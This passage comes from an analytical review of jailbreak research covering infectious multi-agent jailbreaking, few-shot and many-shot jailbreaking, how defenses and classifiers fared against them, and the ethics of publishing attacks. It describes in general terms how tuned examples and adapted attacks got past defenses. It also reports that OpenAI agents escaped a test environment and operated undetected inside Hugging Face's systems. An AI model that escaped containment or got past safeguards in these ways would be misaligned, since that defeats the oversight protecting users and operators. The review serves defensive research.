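The last result is probably the most important for judging *Agent Smith* today. It involves a different kind of attack, but it shows that spread between agents isn't limited to small models from 2023 or to agents that chat at random.

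Infectious jailbreaking has also become a standard topic in surveys, though they do not always describe it accurately. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) covers it under its own heading but repeats the misleading impression from the original abstract that one image in one agent jailbroke over a million others. 贺's *面向多智能体的传染性越狱* (2026), a student's seminar slides from the Beijing Institute of Technology, gives the correct starting share of one carrier in 1,024 and criticizes the test environment as too idealized.

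*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists ways for operators to stop an attack that is already spreading. Some, such as quarantining and rebuilding agents' memories or restoring from protected backups, raise γ, and others, such as turning off automatic forwarding and dividing up networks, lower β. Operators can use any of them without first understanding the attack, a practical advantage over a defense that has to recognize a harmful output.

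The same analysis separates laboratory demonstrations from real incidents. In one real incident, a destructive instruction got into an official release of Amazon's Q extension through a compromised credential. In another, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. According to *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the agents escaped a restricted test environment and operated inside Hugging Face's systems for days before anyone detected them. Neither incident was an infectious jailbreak.

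## How did aligned models and added defenses fare against few-shot jailbreaking?

A few-shot jailbreak includes sample exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. It works because language models tend to continue a pattern. Many-shot jailbreaking, which Anil, Durmus and colleagues described in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), exploits the same tendency but needs hundreds of examples, so it only works on models that accept very long prompts.

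In *Improved Few-Shot Jailbreaking Can Circumvent Aligned Language Models and Their Defenses* (2024), Zheng, Pang and colleagues tested whether a handful of examples could jailbreak an aligned model. With plain examples, 32 got nothing harmful out of Llama-2-7B-Chat, a well-aligned open model from Meta, and it took 64 to reach a 92% success rate. The improved attack reached a slightly higher rate with only four examples.

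### Results on models from 2023 and 2024

The team tested five open models with seven or eight billion parameters on 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, the source of the targets in *Agent Smith*. They tried each request three times and counted a success if any attempt worked. A keyword check counted every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and a classifier based on Meta's Llama Guard checked whether the answer was harmful.

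According to the classifier, the attack succeeded on 96% of requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat with either four or eight examples. Llama-3-8B-Instruct was harder to jailbreak, and the attack needed 32 examples to reach 88%. The classifier may be slightly too strict here, since it also flagged 8% of answers in some runs where the keyword check found no successes. With eight examples, the rates on the other three open models were 94% to 98%. On the November 2023 version of GPT-4, the attack reached 86% with two examples.

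Zheng and colleagues also checked some ways these numbers could be inflated. Most of their tests cut answers off after 100 tokens, or roughly 75 words. With a limit of 512, the success rate on Llama-2 was 100%, and on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, it was 92%. Leaving out examples that resembled the test request lowered the main result only from 96% to 94%. The attack clearly worked on these models, but they are all far behind current ones, so the percentages now mainly show how well the alignment training of that period held up.

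### Seven defenses for Llama-2

The more useful part of the paper today is the set of defenses that the team added to Llama-2, one at a time:

- **Safety reminders** are sentences around the user's request that tell the model to answer responsibly.
- **Refusal examples** are the attack in reverse: one, two or four sample exchanges in which the assistant refuses.
- **A perplexity filter** rejects text that a small language model finds improbable. For n tokens, perplexity is exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability the small model gives to token i after reading the earlier ones. Gibberish scores high and ordinary prose scores low.
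- **Retokenization** feeds the model the same text in smaller pieces than usual.
- **Random perturbation** makes several copies of the prompt, alters some characters in each and combines the model's responses. The team tested three versions, with 20% of characters altered in the main comparison.
- **Safer decoding** blends the model's probabilities for the next token with those of a second model trained specially for safety.
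- **An output classifier** reads the finished answer and replaces it with a refusal if it looks unsafe.

The table gives success rates in percent, as measured by the classifier. The full attack uses examples tuned to the target, and the last column shows results without that tuning.

| Defense | 2 examples | 4 examples | 8 examples | 8 examples, untuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 96 | 96 | 38 |
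| Safety reminders | 74 | 96 | 94 | 44 |
| Refusal examples | 16–38 | 86–94 | 94–96 | 30–34 |
| Perplexity filter | 58 | 96 | 96 | 38 |
| Retokenization | 64 | 94 | 96 | 70 |
| Random perturbation | 2–10 | 56–76 | 86–90 | 44–70 |
| Safer decoding | 74 | 96 | 94 | 84 |
| Output classifier | 82 | 98 | 96 | 34 |

Refusal examples and random perturbation helped against attacks that used two harmful examples, but an attacker could get past either defense by using eight. With four refusal examples and four harmful ones, the attack still succeeded 86% of the time, so the outcome doesn't depend simply on which kind is more numerous.

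The perplexity filter had no effect on few-shot jailbreaking because the prompts are mostly natural prose and scored below the filter's threshold. It completely stopped another attack that adds strings of nonsense to the prompt.

Zheng and colleagues changed the attack specifically to get past the output classifier. With two examples, the adapted attack succeeded more often against the defended model (82%) than the original did against the undefended one (58%). The defense and the scoring classifier are both based on Llama Guard, yet the defense passed nearly all the answers that the scoring classifier marked as harmful. The two must have differed in their instructions or in the text they read, but the paper doesn't explain how.

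The choice of judge also mattered against one version of random perturbation, where attacks with two examples succeeded 90% of the time when judged by keywords and 4% when judged by the classifier. Most of the answers that passed the keyword check probably contained neither a refusal nor anything harmful. In Zheng's later work on benchmarks, giving the same answer to every question got top marks from AI judges, which is another reason to be cautious about automatic scores.

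### Defenses that made the attack easier

The paper's main finding is that tuned examples overcame nearly every defense. With untuned examples, several defenses left Llama-2 more vulnerable than it was with no defense. Eight untuned examples succeeded on 38% of requests to the undefended model, compared with 84% with safer decoding and 70% with retokenization or one version of perturbation.

Zheng and colleagues offer an explanation only for safety reminders, which change Llama-2's default instructions and so may weaken its alignment. Retokenization and perturbation might similarly make the model's refusals less reliable, because they give it text in a form it rarely saw during safety training, but the researchers did not test this.

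A rate of 38% is 19 of the 50 requests, and the usual margin of error runs from about 26% to 52%. The increases to 44% with reminders and 50% with another version of perturbation could therefore be chance. The increases to 70% and 84% are too large to be chance. The averages for a single attempt also rose, from 25% with no defense to 47% with retokenization and 63% with safer decoding.

The length of the answers is a bigger uncertainty. When the team let the undefended model write up to 512 tokens, the untuned attack's success rate fell from 38% to 14%, and they didn't repeat the defense tests at that length. The size of the effect is therefore unclear, but the evidence is sufficient that anyone adding a defense to an aligned model should check that it works better than no defense.

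### Testing defenses against attackers who adapt

The output classifier's failure was typical. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran adaptive attacks on 12 published defenses. The original papers had reported near-zero attack success rates for most of these defenses, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, including 100% against Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to resist jailbreaks. The attacks bypassed three of the four stand-alone filters more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time.

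They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. On a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the humans as a group succeeded in every case.

These attackers had a lot of computing power and, for some filters, access to the filter's confidence score. An ordinary user wouldn't have those, but the conditions are fair because Nasr and colleagues were asking whether the defenses work against a determined attacker. They concluded that a test can fail to break a defense but can never prove it robust. The low numbers in Zheng's table, such as 2% for perturbation against two examples, therefore measure only one attack, and others could succeed more often.

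*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) describes adaptive testing of defenses for web-browsing agents as limited in scope.

### Training and formatting

Developers can also train a model against the attack itself. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) describes an early attempt that only delayed the problem, because harmful answers still appeared once the prompt contained enough examples. The mathematics shows why. If p is the probability the model gives to a harmful answer after n examples, Anil and colleagues found that roughly

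−log p = C · n^(−α),

so the left side shrinks, and the harmful answer becomes more likely, as n grows. Training raised C but left α alone. Doubling C means that an attacker needs 2^(1/α) times as many examples to get back to the same p, which is a delay and nothing more. Anthropic had more success with classifying and modifying prompts before the model read them, which in one case cut the success rate from 61% to 2%.

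Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, changed α as well. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 conversations, some ordinary and some with long runs of bad examples followed by a proper response, and tested it with prompts that held up to 48 examples. On three sets of harmful questions, the share of acceptable answers rose from 54–79% to 96–99%. On a set designed to make the model insult the user, it rose from about 4% to at least 97%. The trained model also refused fewer harmless requests, but in long everyday conversations AI judges preferred the original model's replies by more than two to one.

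They combined this with a formatting defense. A chat model reads a conversation with hidden markers that show which parts come from the user and which from the assistant, and a company hosting the model can strip out any markers that users type. This defense alone brought acceptable answers to 99% or 100% on the harmful questions, but only to between 27% and 46% on the insults. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that it helped partly because their small model didn't understand the substitutes an attacker would use for the markers, so larger models might benefit less.

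Zheng's attack assumes that the attacker knows the target's conversation format, so this defense bears directly on it. He and his coauthors expected hidden or randomized formats to make the attack less effective. Secrecy isn't sufficient, though, since the attack worked on GPT-4, whose format wasn't public. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) measured how a model internally represents who is speaking, and found that the model could recover the roles from writing style after every marker was removed. When the whole conversation was labeled as user text, style still outweighed the labels. Stripping markers is easy and worth doing, but a model that relies on style can still mistake a user's text for its own.

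### Classifiers at the large laboratories

The large developers now rely heavily on classifiers around the model. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes one classifier that checks the user's prompt and another that checks the answer as the model writes it, and reports that the second reduces many-shot jailbreaking and other attacks. Attackers later got past this pair by scattering a request through harmless text or having the model answer in coded language.

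Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore switched to a classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries to the old system and two in 226,000 to the new one. The new rate is about half the old one, but with only two cases the difference could be chance. To reduce computation, the final version screens all traffic with a lightweight check of the model's internal activity and sends only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. It used about one-fortieth of the computation of the first version of the new classifier and flagged only 0.05% of real traffic. In over 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a single method that got detailed answers to all eight target questions.

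This is much stronger evidence than a fixed list of 50 requests, because people were paid to adapt to the system. But it covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while AdvBench covers a much wider range of topics. Experts working outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version of the classifiers, using substantial effort and automated tools. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has also reported an automated attack that beat both Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5.

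Developers describe the same layered approach in recent system cards, the safety reports published with new models. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours searching automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, and says it reproduces, fixes and retests the ones people report. In its safety overview, OpenAI describes the newer GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than GPT-5.6 Sol. When Claude Fable 5's classifiers detect a cybersecurity request, a weaker model answers instead, according to Anthropic's system card. Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1 but acknowledged that its classifiers still block some harmless uses.

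A jailbreak can now have political consequences. In June 2026 the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a reported way to bypass Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic called the problem narrow but disabled both models for all customers, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The government lifted the controls about two weeks later, after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner article *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

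There doesn't appear to be a published test of Zheng's attack on any current model. OpenAI reruns jailbreaks from earlier testing periods on its new models, and this attack might be among them. The closest published evidence is Ackerman and Panickssery's tests with four examples, but they used plain examples, and their model gave acceptable answers to at least 93% of the harmful questions even before the extra training. The original attack would probably do much worse against a current commercial system, since its prompts contain openly harmful text that an input classifier should catch. The 2024 results don't show how well a version adapted to today's classifiers would work.

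### Should researchers publish attacks like this one?

In their impact statement, Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that people could cause harm by misusing the method against deployed systems. They say this shows the need for robust, adaptive defenses, and offer the attack as a baseline for future safety research. It is less clear how they handled the materials, because they wrote on the conference's checklist both that they had shared their code and data in the supplementary files and that they would share the jailbreaking data only with responsible institutions and people.

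Anthropic gave fuller reasons for publishing the many-shot attack. It argued that the attack was so simple that others would soon find it, that more researchers could fix it faster, and that jailbreaks should be dealt with before models could do catastrophic harm. It also briefed other developers confidentially in advance, which Zheng and colleagues don't mention doing in their statement. Nasr and colleagues add that without public attacks, developers would keep deploying defenses that only look robust.

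In *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025), Rando argues that most new jailbreak papers just raise success rates on well-known weaknesses. He thinks a paper should uncover a new vulnerability, ideally in a system that its developers claim is robust. In comments he included in the ICLR Blogposts version, some of his colleagues replied that even incremental work builds a community and shared knowledge.

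The few-shot paper only partly meets Rando's standard. It improves on a known attack, which he discourages, but its tests of seven defenses gave developers information they needed, especially about the defenses that made things worse. The paper could have reported most of those results with less detail about the attack.

The added risk from publishing was probably small in 2024. The main targets were open models, and as Ackerman and Panickssery point out, anyone who has a model's weights can train the safety out of it without a jailbreak. This argument is weaker for closed models such as GPT-4, and weakens further as models improve. Anthropic's case for publishing in 2024 rested partly on its view that the models of the time didn't pose truly catastrophic risks. In the Fable 5 system card, Anthropic says that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The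 case for telling the developer first and publishing the details only after a fix is much stronger for an attack that works on such a model.
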